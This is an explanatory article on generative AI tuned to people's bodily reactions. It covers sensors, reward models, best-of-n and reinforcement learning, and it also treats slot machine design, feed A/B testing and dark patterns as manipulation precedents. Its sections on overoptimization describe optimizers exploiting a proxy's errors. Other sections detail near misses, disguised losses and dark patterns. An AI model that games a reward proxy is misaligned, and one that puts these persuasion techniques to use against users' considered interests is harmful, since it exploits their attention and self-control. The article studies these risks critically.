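# Generative AI optimized for bodily reactions as a manipulation risk

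## How a generator can be tuned to a person's reactions

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound and video. Developers can tune these models to people's reactions by measuring how someone responds to one output and using that measurement to shape the next. The reaction may be a star rating, a click, viewing time, pulse, sweat on a fingertip or brain activity. Much of this work has ordinary aims, such as matching ads to buyers or adjusting films for squeamish viewers. But the content that draws the strongest reaction may not be what people enjoy or would choose on reflection, and a system built to increase reactions could end up exploiting weaknesses in attention, desire and self-control.

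Concern about tuning content to people's reactions began with recommender systems, which pick the next post or video from a stock that other people made. Early ones optimized heavily for clicks, views and likes. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), metrics based on engagement (observable use of a product) often fail to address addiction and weakened relationships, or make them worse. A generator isn't limited to a finite stock. *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and Xia, 2026) proposes generating each video ad when it is shown, instead of choosing among finished ads, and then refining it as users respond.

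### The loop and its parts

Suppose an app makes eight ten-second clips of a thunderstorm and plays them to a viewer who wears a smartwatch. It keeps the two during which her pulse rose most, makes eight variations on them, and plays her the new batch. After twenty rounds, the app has selected clips only for their effect on her pulse.

The model that makes the clips is the generator. The watch is the sensor, and what it records is the reaction signal. A rule turns the recording into a single number called the score, which here is the rise in beats per minute over the viewer's resting pulse. The app then uses the scores to drop six clips and vary two, and this step is the update. Engineers call the arrangement a closed loop because each measured reaction changes what comes next.

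Real systems are less reliable than this. In *FRAME VR*, Sribabu, Rai and colleagues (2026) built a film that rearranges itself as someone watches it on a virtual-reality headset. It picks among existing scenes from restaurant inspections rather than generating new ones. The system uses the headset's face tracking to measure how far the viewer's nose wrinkling and lip raising exceed her resting face. It requests a gentler scene after a strong reaction and a more disgusting one after a weak reaction, which pulls reactions toward the middle, but a designer could choose a different target. In a trial with 36 women, 57 of the 108 scene choices had no usable facial reading, and the next scene moved in the requested direction for only 36 of the 108. The trial was inconclusive on whether the film's intensity suited viewers better than that of a stored replay.

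*Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (Bellemare-Pepin, Thölke and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop system in which a generative image model repaints the frames of old films while electrodes record the viewer's brain waves. The irregularity of those waves sets the prompt and the strength of the repainting. The system recomputes that irregularity 30 times a second, but each reading summarizes the last two seconds, so a reading based entirely on new data comes only every two seconds. The system is not designed to raise or lower the irregularity, and its makers did not test its effect on viewers.

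### What the signals measure

The table orders the common signals from the most deliberate response to the most direct measurement of the body.

| Reaction signal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | What people report feeling or preferring | Whatever they do not notice or will not admit |
| Clicks and viewing time | What people do | Why they did it, and whether they were glad afterwards |
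| Pupil size | Activation and mental effort | The cause: a brighter picture also shrinks the pupil |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | Bodily activation | Whether the feeling is pleasant |
| EEG (electrodes on the scalp) | Electrical activity of the brain, within milliseconds | Its exact location, and much of the signal under the noise |
| fMRI (a brain scanner) | Changes in blood oxygen, to within a few millimeters | Anything fast, and anyone outside a scanner |

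Ratings come closest to asking people what they think, but few people give them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a workshop report, notes that few people use user controls or other forms of explicit feedback. Clicks and viewing time appeal to companies in large part because they require no effort from the user.

Skin conductance is inexpensive to record but easy to misread, because it shows arousal without showing whether the arousal is pleasant. Sweat glands respond to the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, and damp skin conducts electricity more easily. In *Facial thermal variations* (2017), participants easily told pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones, but their skin conductance did not differ between the two. It was higher for both than for neutral pictures. A generator tuned to this signal alone could earn the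 same score with last-minute goals as with car crashes. *Psychophysiological research in real-world environments* (2025) therefore advises pairing skin conductance with other measurements or with the person's own account. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (2026) notes that exertion, movement and room temperature also shift the signal.

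Other bodily signals have similar problems. *Arousal Effects on Pupil Size, Heart Rate, and Skin Conductance* (Wang, Baird and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers commonly use heart rate as an index of the parasympathetic branch of the nervous system, which calms the body, and skin conductance as an index of the sympathetic branch. The two need not change together. *Emotional valence through pupil* (2026) reports that pupil size responds to both the strength and the pleasantness of an emotion, but also to the task and to properties of the picture. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose EEG because heart signals are slower and less specific to mental states, and because film viewers' facial expressions often don't match their feelings. They concede that no single EEG feature captures a mental state. Measuring brain activity does not by itself make the score a better measure of what a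 person wants.

### Measured and predicted reactions

People tire and can watch only so many clips a day. Developers get around this limit with a reward model, a second model that learns from recorded reactions to predict the score of new content. The generator can then try thousands of candidates with nobody watching. When the second model predicts brain activity, researchers call it an encoding model.

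When a generator is tuned to a predictor instead of people's measured reactions, a high score may mean that its output affects people, or only that it exploits the predictor's mistakes. Only a test on people can show which. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested nine predictors of the EEG response to an image. The best reached an average correlation of 0.34 with real recordings, against a conservative estimate of 0.39 for the most that noise in the data allows. That is respectable for EEG, but it leaves most of the variation in any one recording unexplained. *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (2026) describes a system even further from measurement, in which AI personas play the audience and suggest changes to a video. Its impact statement lists audience manipulation as a theoretical risk that the developers have not tested.

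### Three ways to optimize

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The system generates n candidates, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. This method doesn't require access to the generator's internals.

A second method searches the generator's internal space. An image model can turn a long list of numbers into a picture, and similar lists give similar pictures, so the system can adjust the numbers gradually to get closer to a target reaction. Li and colleagues start from ten random images and score each by how closely the EEG response to it matches the target. A statistical model then estimates which changes to the numbers would raise the score. The system makes those changes, mixes and mutates the best candidates, and generates new pictures from the result.

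The researchers tested this on ten people in two experiments. In the first, participants memorized a picture while their EEG steered the generated images toward it, and their ratings of the resemblance rose over ten rounds. The researchers excluded four of the ten from the correlation analyses because of poor recordings. In the second, the participants' own ratings, not their EEG, steered the images toward producing pleasant feelings, and average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). The researchers had told participants the goals of the study, so some of that rise may also be due to politeness.

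Reinforcement learning, the third method, changes the generator itself, so that it produces high-scoring output from the start. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here x is the input, such as a prompt together with whatever the system has on record about the viewer, and y is the output. The function r gives the score, from a sensor or from a reward model. The policy π is the generator in training, treated as a set of probabilities over possible outputs, and E is the average over many inputs and outputs. The reference model π₀ is usually the generator as it was before this training. The KL divergence, D, measures how much the two models differ by averaging the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) over outputs of the new model. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as the new one gives more probability to outputs that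 the old one would rarely produce. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. When β is near zero the score dominates, and raising it keeps the generator closer to its old behavior.

Best-of-n sampling can be measured on the same scale. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives its divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. A variant in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which draws a random number of candidates and keeps the best, comes very close to the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence. A company could therefore get much of the effect of training a generator just by selecting among its outputs.

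The KL penalty gives limited protection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model to represent the true goal and optimized against an imperfect proxy for it. Past a certain point, further optimization against the proxy lowered the gold score. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence from the original model.

### A worked example

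Suppose a clip's score has a correlation of 0.3 (a figure invented for illustration) with the pleasure it gives, and both are normally distributed across the candidate clips. A clip that scores s standard deviations above the mean then gives, on average, pleasure 0.3 × s standard deviations above the mean.

The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the sensor's readings have a correlation of 0.3 with pleasure, picking the candidate with the highest reading gains 0.3 × 1.54, or about 0.46 standard deviations of pleasure. For 1,000 draws, SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* gives an expected distance of 6.48 standard deviations between the lowest and the highest, so the highest lies on average 3.24 above the mean and the gain is about 0.97. A hundred times as many candidates therefore roughly doubles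 the gain. A better sensor with a correlation of 0.6 does about as much, raising the gain from ten candidates to 0.92.

Suppose the same score also correlates −0.1 with considered well-being, meaning how good for them the person judges the experience to have been, on reflection. The same selection then lowers well-being by about 0.15 standard deviations with 10 candidates and 0.32 with 1,000. Nothing in the loop would reveal this drop. The score and pleasure both rise, so a developer who checked only those two would report a success.

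The arithmetic holds only if the correlation persists at the extremes, and it may not. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as the true value plus an independent error and examines the effect of increasingly strong selection. If the error is "light-tailed", meaning that huge errors are extremely rare, stronger selection keeps raising the true value of the selected items. If it is heavy-tailed, the highest scores are nearly all errors, and the selected items are on average no better than a random pick. The two language reward models examined in the paper looked light-tailed. Body sensors could well have heavier tails, since a jerk of the arm can affect the reading more than any picture does, and the top-scoring clip out of 1,000 might be the one during which the viewer sneezed. Capping the score helps. Harm is more likely when a clean signal reliably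 tracks the wrong thing, because random error of this kind mostly makes a loop useless.

### Wanting, liking and superstimuli

Addiction research offers one explanation for why a person's reactions can run against their well-being. Since the late 1980s, the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that being driven to seek something (wanting) and enjoying it (liking) depend on partly separate brain systems. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two reward-related regions never ate, drank or pursued anything of their own accord, yet they showed the normal signs of enjoyment when a sweet solution reached their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more but not enjoy it more. In people, suppressing dopamine lowers wanting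 and leaves liking intact. In one experiment, cocaine users kept pressing a button that delivered a dose too small to feel, while insisting that both available buttons gave a placebo.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) adds that liking depends on a few small and fragile "hotspots", whereas the circuitry of wanting is large and robust. If so, optimization might raise wanting more easily than liking, though this is conjecture. The distinction does apply to clicks, return visits and hours watched, which measure pursuit, and pursuit is weak evidence of enjoyment. Near misses on slot machines, losing spins that look almost like wins, may be an example of pursuit without enjoyment.

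The theory is a limited guide to media. Its core evidence concerns drugs and sweet tastes, and Robinson and Berridge are assessing their own idea. Other researchers instead hold that addicts mainly seek relief from withdrawal and distress. People also vary widely in susceptibility. For example, 25 to 40 percent of those who try heroin become addicted.

Ethology, the study of animal behavior, gives another reason for the same worry. In the mid-twentieth century, Niko Tinbergen gave songbirds plaster dummy eggs. Birds that laid pale blue eggs with gray dapples preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, so large that they kept sliding off it. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, responded more strongly to a red knitting needle with three white bands than to an accurate model of the parent's head. These dummies are called superstimuli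 because they draw a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved. Tinbergen found them by varying one feature at a time and counting pecks, which is a slow, manual version of the loop.

The evidence in humans is weaker. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argued in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) that junk food, pornography and television work in this way. In experiments, people have preferred some exaggerated body shapes, and a comparison of 776 painted portraits with photographs found larger, rounder eyes and lips in the paintings. These results show that people can find exaggeration pleasing, but not that it makes them abandon their real interests as the songbirds did. No one has demonstrated that a generator could find an image with that effect on a person.

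### What counts as manipulation

On most accounts, it isn't manipulation when a horror film raises the pulse of someone who bought a ticket to be frightened, or when a doctor changes a patient's mind by giving reasons. So a strong reaction or a changed decision is not enough for something to count as manipulation.

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that is intentional and hidden and that exploits weak points in how a person decides. The first two conditions are hard to apply to a reaction-tuned system. A loop that raises viewing time has no intention in the everyday sense, although the company that chose the score may. Hiddenness alone is little evidence of manipulation. Only 4 of the 35 people who watched Sribabu and colleagues' films thought that any of the films had responded to them, but they had volunteered for a study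 of whether a film could suit them better.

Michael Klenk rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden, since people can see that someone is playing on their guilt and still give in. He defines manipulation by carelessness: the influencer picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. A system that optimizes for reactions fits this description closely. The definition may also cover much advertising and entertainment, which those who require hiddenness would count against it.

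*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group largely from Google DeepMind that includes Susser, defines manipulative AI output without requiring intention. Output is manipulative if it is likely to change beliefs, preferences or behavior by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way that degrades the person's decision-making. The paper also borrows bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason by working outside awareness and influence that counters reason by stirring a desire the person feels but would rather not act on. A workable definition for reaction-tuned systems covers both kinds by treating manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's decision-making or exploits its weaknesses instead of engaging it. Under this definition, a video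 app would be manipulative if it saved its cliffhangers for after midnight for a user who had asked for help getting to sleep, even if the user was told what it was doing.

Four questions then decide how serious any particular case is.

1. Does tuning raise the reaction? The fair comparison is the same generator without the tuning, on real people, because a reward model cannot vouch for its own predictions.
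2. Does it beat what ordinary selection of human-made content achieves? A generated clip that outdoes a random video may still lose to the best of a million existing ones.
3. Does the reaction lead people to act against their own interests or considered wishes? Sleep, spending and later regret bear on this in a way that a raised pulse does not.
4. Does it work cheaply on many people? A loop that needs a brain scanner and an hour of one volunteer's patience poses a different problem from one that runs on every phone.

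## Slot machines

Companies tuned slot machines to people's reactions long before generative AI existed. Designers choose the odds, speed, sounds and pictures, casinos keep the games that earn well, and designers copy those games in later ones. This process is slow, and it measures players' reactions by the money they lose. Psychologists have studied slot machines for decades, so there is better evidence of how particular features affect people than there is for most newer products.

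### How a spin works

On a modern machine, a random-number generator determines the result, and the spinning reels only display it. The generator runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly a thousand per second. When the player presses the button, the machine takes the current value and shows the reel positions that match it, as Pisklak, Yong and Spetch explain in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (2019). Practice doesn't improve the odds, and a long losing run doesn't make a win more likely.

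Slot machines pay out after an unpredictable number of plays. Psychologists call this variable-ratio reward, although strictly it is a random-ratio schedule, since every spin has the same chance of winning. People and animals that receive only occasional rewards tend to keep going for a long time after the rewards stop. One reason may be that the change is hard to detect. Someone who has won on every play will notice the first loss. But on a machine that pays on one spin in five, ten losses in a row have a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so a player who has just had such a run has little reason to think anything has changed. When Pisklak and colleagues secretly removed all the wins from a simple game, many of the students playing it played more than 100 further spins, although each one cost them money.

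A faster slot machine costs the player more per hour. The average hourly loss is the stake times the number of spins per hour times the house edge, the share of each bet that the machine keeps on average. With a hypothetical stake of 20 cents and an edge of 10 percent, the player loses an average of $12 an hour at 600 spins an hour and $24 at 1,200. A faster game also leaves the player less time between bets to think about stopping.

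### Losses disguised as wins

Traditional three-reel machines usually take a bet on a single line of symbols. Multi-line machines let the player bet on 20 or more lines at once, so some lines can pay out while the player loses money overall. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The machine flashes the paying lines, plays sounds much like those for a real win and adds 15 cents to the player's credits, even though the player has lost 5 cents. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

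A hypothetical session shows how much this can distort a player's impression. Over 100 spins at 20 cents each, the player stakes $20. Ten spins are real wins that pay $1.50 on average, twenty are disguised losses that return 15 cents each, and seventy return nothing. The player gets back $18, a loss of $2. But the machine has played its winning sounds 30 times, and only ten of those spins returned more than the 20-cent stake.

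People's bodies also respond to losses disguised as wins. Mike Dixon and colleagues at the University of Waterloo measured skin conductance while people played a commercial slot machine. According to *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, wins produced larger responses than losses, and in a simulator the response grew with the size of the win. Dixon's group reported in 2010 that responses to disguised losses resembled responses to wins. A net loss can therefore excite people about as much as a gain, whether or not they enjoy it.

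Sound causes part of this effect. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, had people play two versions of a realistic simulator. One played positive sounds after disguised losses, as commercial machines do, and the other played a negative sound after all losses. The researchers timed players' pauses before the next spin, because people usually pause longer after a win. With the negative sound, pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses. Players' estimates of how often they had won also fell, though only in some conditions. The payouts didn't explain these differences, so this is fairly direct evidence that presentation alone can change how people respond to losing money.

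### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. A near miss in basketball helps the player adjust the next throw, but one on a slot machine gives no useful feedback, because the next spin has the same odds whatever the reels displayed. The psychologist B.F. Skinner proposed in 1953 that near misses keep people gambling anyway, and Pisklak and colleagues complain that researchers have largely taken this for granted.

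*Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known experiment, which used a game with two reels of six icons each. Either the player or the computer chose an icon on the left reel, and the player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same one. One spin in six won, two in six stopped one place away, and three in six stopped farther off. Forty volunteers rated how pleased they were with each result and how much they wanted to keep playing.

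When the volunteers had chosen the icon themselves, they found near misses less pleasant than clear misses but had a stronger desire to continue playing after them. This would be expected if people can want something more while liking it less. The increase in desire was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations as estimated from the test statistic. Most of it came from spins in which the chosen icon passed through the winning position and stopped just beyond it. When the computer had chosen the icon, near misses did not increase the desire to play.

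A second group of 15 people played the game in an fMRI scanner. The ventral striatum and the anterior insula, two areas that also responded to wins, were more active after near misses than after clear misses. Clark and colleagues propose that this activity is why near misses encourage gambling, but that is doubtful as a full explanation because the extra activity appeared whether or not the player had chosen the icon, while the desire to continue rose only when the player had. Insula activity was higher in people whose ratings showed a stronger effect of near misses, but the group was small and the statistical threshold lenient. The study relied on ratings and did not test whether near misses made anyone play longer.

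Other researchers have tested whether near misses make people play longer, with poor results. Pisklak and colleagues found problems in the two experiments most often cited in support of the effect. In the first, Kassinove and Schare (2001) showed three groups near misses on 15, 30 or 45 percent of spins, then removed both the wins and the near misses. The 30 percent group made 10.3 further plays on average, compared with 5.9 and 6.7 for the others. But the standard deviation in every group was larger than the average, so a few very persistent players may account for the difference. In the second, by Côté and colleagues (2003), people played longer if near misses continued after the wins had stopped. But in the earlier part of that experiment, a near miss had come before every win, so a near miss signaled a 75 percent chance of winning on the next spin, which it does not do on real slot machines.

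Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test with students, who paid 5 cents a play for a game that lit up three circles in turn and paid 40 cents when all three were red. After 300 plays, the researchers replaced the wins with near misses for some students and with "far misses" for others. Of 296 students, 178 continued past that point, and those who saw near misses did not play significantly longer than those who saw far misses. Two similar experiments with eight pigeons each also found no reliable difference. In one, the birds responded less with near misses than with far misses (613 responses against 784), and in the other they responded more (678 against 573).

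This is weak evidence against the effect. The students' results were only about 2.4 times as likely if near misses have no effect as if they have one, and the sample was large enough to detect a medium effect but could easily have missed a small one. The comparison also made an effect hard to detect, because both kinds of miss had two red circles out of three and differed only in whether the odd one came last or first. A player who saw any two out of three as "close" would have experienced near misses in both groups.

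A further experiment casts doubt on the method. Eight more pigeons learned that a particular circle meant food was coming, and they pecked at it vigorously. When the food stopped, showing this circle on 80 percent of trials instead of 20 percent did not make them persist any longer. Because even a reliable signal of food failed this test, the test is a poor way to find out whether near misses prolong play. This undermines both the earlier positive findings and the new negative ones. Evidence from real gambling is scarce. One analysis of 36 people's play at electronic roulette terminals found no sign that near misses led to more bets or longer play.

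The evidence for an effect on arousal and motivation is stronger. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, found large skin conductance responses to near misses in 10 of 11 studies, and concluded that near misses are more arousing, motivating and frustrating than other losses. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* notes that studies disagree about how large these responses are compared with responses to wins. Some researchers still treat longer play as established. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* repeats the claim that near misses on 30 percent of spins increase persistence. A more cautious reading is that near misses excite people and make them more willing to say they want another go, but nobody has reliably shown that near misses make them play longer. A designer who tuned a game to skin conductance might therefore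 add many near misses without increasing play.

### Absorption and "time on device"

Some players become so absorbed that they lose track of time and their surroundings. Dixon's group calls this dark flow, after the "flow" that musicians and athletes describe. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* compared it in about 110 people who played both a multi-line and a single-line game. Average flow ratings were 1.42 for the multi-line game and 1.32 for the single-line one, a barely significant difference of about a tenth of the standard deviation among players. People with more severe gambling problems reported somewhat more flow, but the correlation of about 0.2 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation. Flow correlated much more strongly with positive mood, at 0.62. Absorption in a slot machine seems to be at least partly enjoyable, so it is hard to treat as a sign of harm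 in itself.

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's book *Addiction by Design* (2012) focuses on absorption and draws on years of fieldwork among gamblers and game designers in Las Vegas. She argues that the industry designs for "time on device", meaning how long a player stays at a machine. According to Schüll, many heavy players come to play mainly to stay in what they call the machine zone, where they forget their worries and lose track of time, rather than to win. Fast play, easy controls and frequent small payouts help to keep them there. Her account explains why people keep playing a game they know they will lose, which a purely financial account does not. But interviews and observation cannot establish how common this experience is among all players, or which features cause it.

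The industry replies that most people play without harm, and surveys support this. *Gambling Spending and Its Concentration on Problem Gamblers* (Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that 8.7 percent of slot players in Québec and 9.9 percent in France had at least a moderate risk of gambling problems on a standard questionnaire. The reply is less reassuring because spending is concentrated among problem gamblers.

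### Who loses the money

In the Australian state of Victoria, 11 percent of adults played gaming machines in 2022–23 and lost 3.4 billion Australian dollars. People with gambling problems made up 0.9 percent of adults, but the State Government of Victoria's *Losses by gambling product and risk status* (2025) estimates that they accounted for 2.3 billion dollars of those losses. *Social and Economic Impacts of Casino Introduction to Massachusetts* (Volberg, Williams and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of casino revenue from at-risk and problem gamblers rose from 74 to 90 percent after three casinos opened in the state, although problem gambling did not become significantly more common. The table compares these figures with those of Fiedler and colleagues.

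| Place and period | Type of gambling | Players included | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2022–23 | Gaming machines | Problem gambling only | 67% |
| Victoria, 2022–23 | Gaming machines | Any level of risk | 95% |
| Québec, 2012 | Slot machines | Moderate risk or worse | 76% |
| France, 2013–14 | Slot machines | Moderate risk or worse | 41% |
| Massachusetts, 2021–22 | All casino gambling | At-risk and problem gamblers | 90% |

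Much of the variation comes from who counts as having a problem and which games the estimate includes. *Gambling consumption and harm* cites a much lower figure for all gambling in Finland, where the 2.8 percent of gamblers with a gambling problem accounted for 18.8 percent of spending. The French and Québec figures also depend on what people told interviewers about their spending, which people often report inaccurately. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) describes an Australian study that asked 514 customers of a betting site how much they had won or lost there in the previous 30 days. Only 4.1 percent came within 10 percent of the true amount. The Québec survey reached 12,008 people, but its spending figures include only 38 in the most severe category, so a few unusually large answers could shift the result.

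Operators' records don't rely on gamblers' memories. In British online gaming, the 20 percent of customers who gambled most brought in just over 90 percent of revenue, according to the research organization NatCen. But these records do not show which customers have a gambling problem, and not all heavy spenders do.

These figures don't prove that machine design causes gambling problems, since people who already have them may seek out the machines. But the concentration of spending among these people matters for any product that a company tunes to revenue. If two-thirds of the money comes from people with gambling problems, a casino that keeps its highest-earning games is selecting mainly for games that get those people to spend, even if it doesn't intend to or know that it is doing so.

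### What regulators have restricted

Great Britain has banned several of these features from online slots. Under Gambling Commission rules introduced in October 2021, a spin must take at least 2.5 seconds, and games may not offer autoplay, which places bets without input from the player. They also may not include features that speed up play or give an illusion of control, or play winning sounds or show winning images when the player gets back no more than the stake. This last rule targets losses disguised as wins. The industry had already agreed in April 2020 to the 2.5-second minimum and to the removal of "turbo" buttons and "slam stops", which let players halt the reels early, according to Alaeddini (2020), *Gambling Commission Consultation on Online Slots Game Design and Reverse Withdrawals*.

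The Commission's own 2023 assessment found that people played less intensely after the changes and did not raise their stakes to make up for the slower spins, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). Some of the other things it measured did not change. Vixio's *UK Slot Design Limits Questionable, Says Panel* (2022) reports that an industry panel a year earlier was more skeptical and thought the rules had done little to limit harm and might even have made the games more fun. All the rules took effect together, so it is hard to tell from either judgment what any one of them did.

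Stake limits followed in 2025, with a maximum of £5 a spin for adults from April 9 and £2 for those aged 18 to 24 from May 21 (Gambling Commission, 2026). Players can still lose heavily under these limits. At one spin every 2.5 seconds, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour and stake up to £7,200. With an assumed house edge of 5 percent, the average loss on that amount would be £360.

Slot revenue has grown since then. According to a summary of the Commission's data by the website AlienWP, revenue from January to March 2026 was £773 million, up 12 percent from a year earlier, and the number of active accounts rose by 6 percent to 4.8 million. Revenue per active account therefore rose by about 6 percent. The average session was 124 spins, down from 136 a year earlier. The number of sessions, calculated by dividing total spins by these averages, rose from about 172 million to 202 million.

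Players may have switched to shorter, more frequent sessions, which could be a real improvement if breaks help them stop. But the same pattern would appear if operators had started counting one long visit as two. For the previous quarter, the trade publication SoloAzar reported a 16 percent fall in slot sessions of more than an hour, and said the regulator had warned that some operators had changed how they measure session length. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened without the limits. NatCen is carrying out a formal evaluation, and the Gambling Commission expects the first findings by the end of 2026.

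Similar rules will apply to new physical machines in Britain's main category from June 2027. These machines must offer time and loss limits and display how much the player has won or lost overall, and they may not have turbo or slam-stop features, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*. Existing machines are exempt, so older designs will remain in use until their owners replace them. Finland has drafted a ban on online autoplay and a cap on slot stakes, according to Evans (2026) in *Finland's latest draft regulations ban online autoplay and enforce maximum slot stakes*. Germany, by contrast, has relaxed its tight cap on online slot stakes and will have operators track players' behavior, as Goodman (2026) describes in *Germany raises online slot stake limits, operators to track player behaviours*.

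### What a fixed machine cannot do

A conventional slot game has the same rules, sounds and pictures for everyone who plays it. Its designers can use past revenue to learn which features work across all players, with those who lose more counting for more, but the game cannot adapt to each player. If one player stays for the music and another for reels that stop just past the jackpot, both get the same mixture. A generator with access to each player's reactions could give them different games and change the theme or sound just when a player usually leaves. It could also try features no designer had thought of.

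Nobody knows how much difference personal tuning would make. In the comparison of flow, changing from one line to many had a very small effect on average, but players varied widely in how absorbed they became. If they also vary in which features absorb them, personal tuning could absorb them much more than any single design, but the researchers did not test this. A generated game would also have to compete with machines shaped by decades of commercial selection.

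Regulation would become harder. The British rules work because a regulator can list the features of a game and test for them. In 2026, for example, the games company Stakelogic BV agreed to pay £122,835 after the Gambling Commission found that its slots ran faster than the rules allow (Evans, 2026, *Stakelogic BV to pay £122,835 following slot game timing breaches*). A regulator could check a minimum spin time just as easily in a generated game, but would find it much harder to enforce a ban on misleading sounds or images if every player received different ones.

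## Dark patterns and social media feeds

A website can learn within days which of two buttons earns more by showing each one to half of its visitors, while a casino needs months to learn which of its games earn well. Social media companies go further and select posts for each user based on that user's past reactions. People still make most of these posts, so a feed is also a baseline for generative AI, which would have to outperform ordinary selection from human-made content.

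### From Fogg's model to the A/B test

In the late 1990s the behavior scientist B. J. Fogg founded a laboratory at Stanford University to study persuasive technology, meaning products designed to change what people think or do. In *A Behavior Model for Persuasive Design* (2009), Fogg argues that a person acts only when they have enough motivation, enough ability and a prompt at the same moment. Motivation and ability can partly compensate for each other, so someone who badly wants to see a photo will hunt for a forgotten password, while someone only mildly curious will do no more than tap. A message such as "Maya tagged you in a photo" prompts the recipient and adds some motivation, and a link that opens the photo in one tap makes it easy to act.

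Fogg's model works better as a checklist than as a theory. It has no units for motivation or ability, so a designer can always explain a failed prompt afterwards by saying one of them was too low. Fogg advised making an action easier before trying to make people want it more, and much of social media follows that advice.

Companies no longer need a theory of why a design works, because they can run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares what they do. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a small change to the ad headlines on Microsoft's search engine Bing. When an engineer tested the change, months after an employee had suggested it, revenue rose by 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. By 2017, several of the largest technology companies were each running more than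 10,000 experiments a year.

Large social media companies have enough users to detect effects too small for a psychology laboratory to measure. Suppose 10 percent of users tap a notification, and new wording would raise that to 10.1 percent. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting the difference takes 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.001² users in each group, or about 1.4 million. A company with a billion users could run more than 300 such tests at once without including anyone twice. But if a test counts only taps, the company cannot tell whether the new wording got more of them by being more useful or more misleading.

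### Dark patterns

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. The table gives an invented example of each main kind.

| Dark pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Hidden cost | A ticket site adds a service fee on the last page |
| Preselection | The box for travel insurance is already ticked |
| Obstruction | Subscribing takes one click, and canceling takes a phone call |
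| Confirmshaming | The button for refusing reads "No thanks, I like paying full price" |
| Trick question | "Untick this box if you would rather not miss our offers" |
| False urgency | A countdown starts again when the page reloads |
| False social proof | A hotel site invents the number of people looking at a room |
| Nagging | An app keeps asking for the user's contacts and offers only "Allow" and "Not now" |

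Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used software to search about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns on 11 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because the software examined only text. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon used such designs too, requiring Prime members to click six times across four pages to cancel, in a process that staff had nicknamed "Iliad". Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over its enrollment and cancellation practices, without admitting wrongdoing.

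Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well dark patterns work in two randomized experiments (*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, 2021). In the first, 1,963 American adults answered survey questions about privacy and then received an offer of identity theft protection that would be free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. Participants did not know that the plan was fictitious.

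The control group could accept or decline. People in the mild group chose between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Those who picked the second had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then give a reason. The aggressive group saw the same screens, but those who kept refusing had to go through up to three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown before they could move on. On the last screen, they had to say whether they were sure they wanted to decline by choosing "No, cancel" or "Yes".

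In the control group, 11.3 percent accepted the plan, compared with 25.8 percent of the group shown mild patterns and 41.9 percent of the group shown aggressive ones. If the patterns deterred no one who would have accepted a plain offer, they account for 56 percent of the acceptances in the mild group and 73 percent in the aggressive group. Tripling the price made no significant difference.

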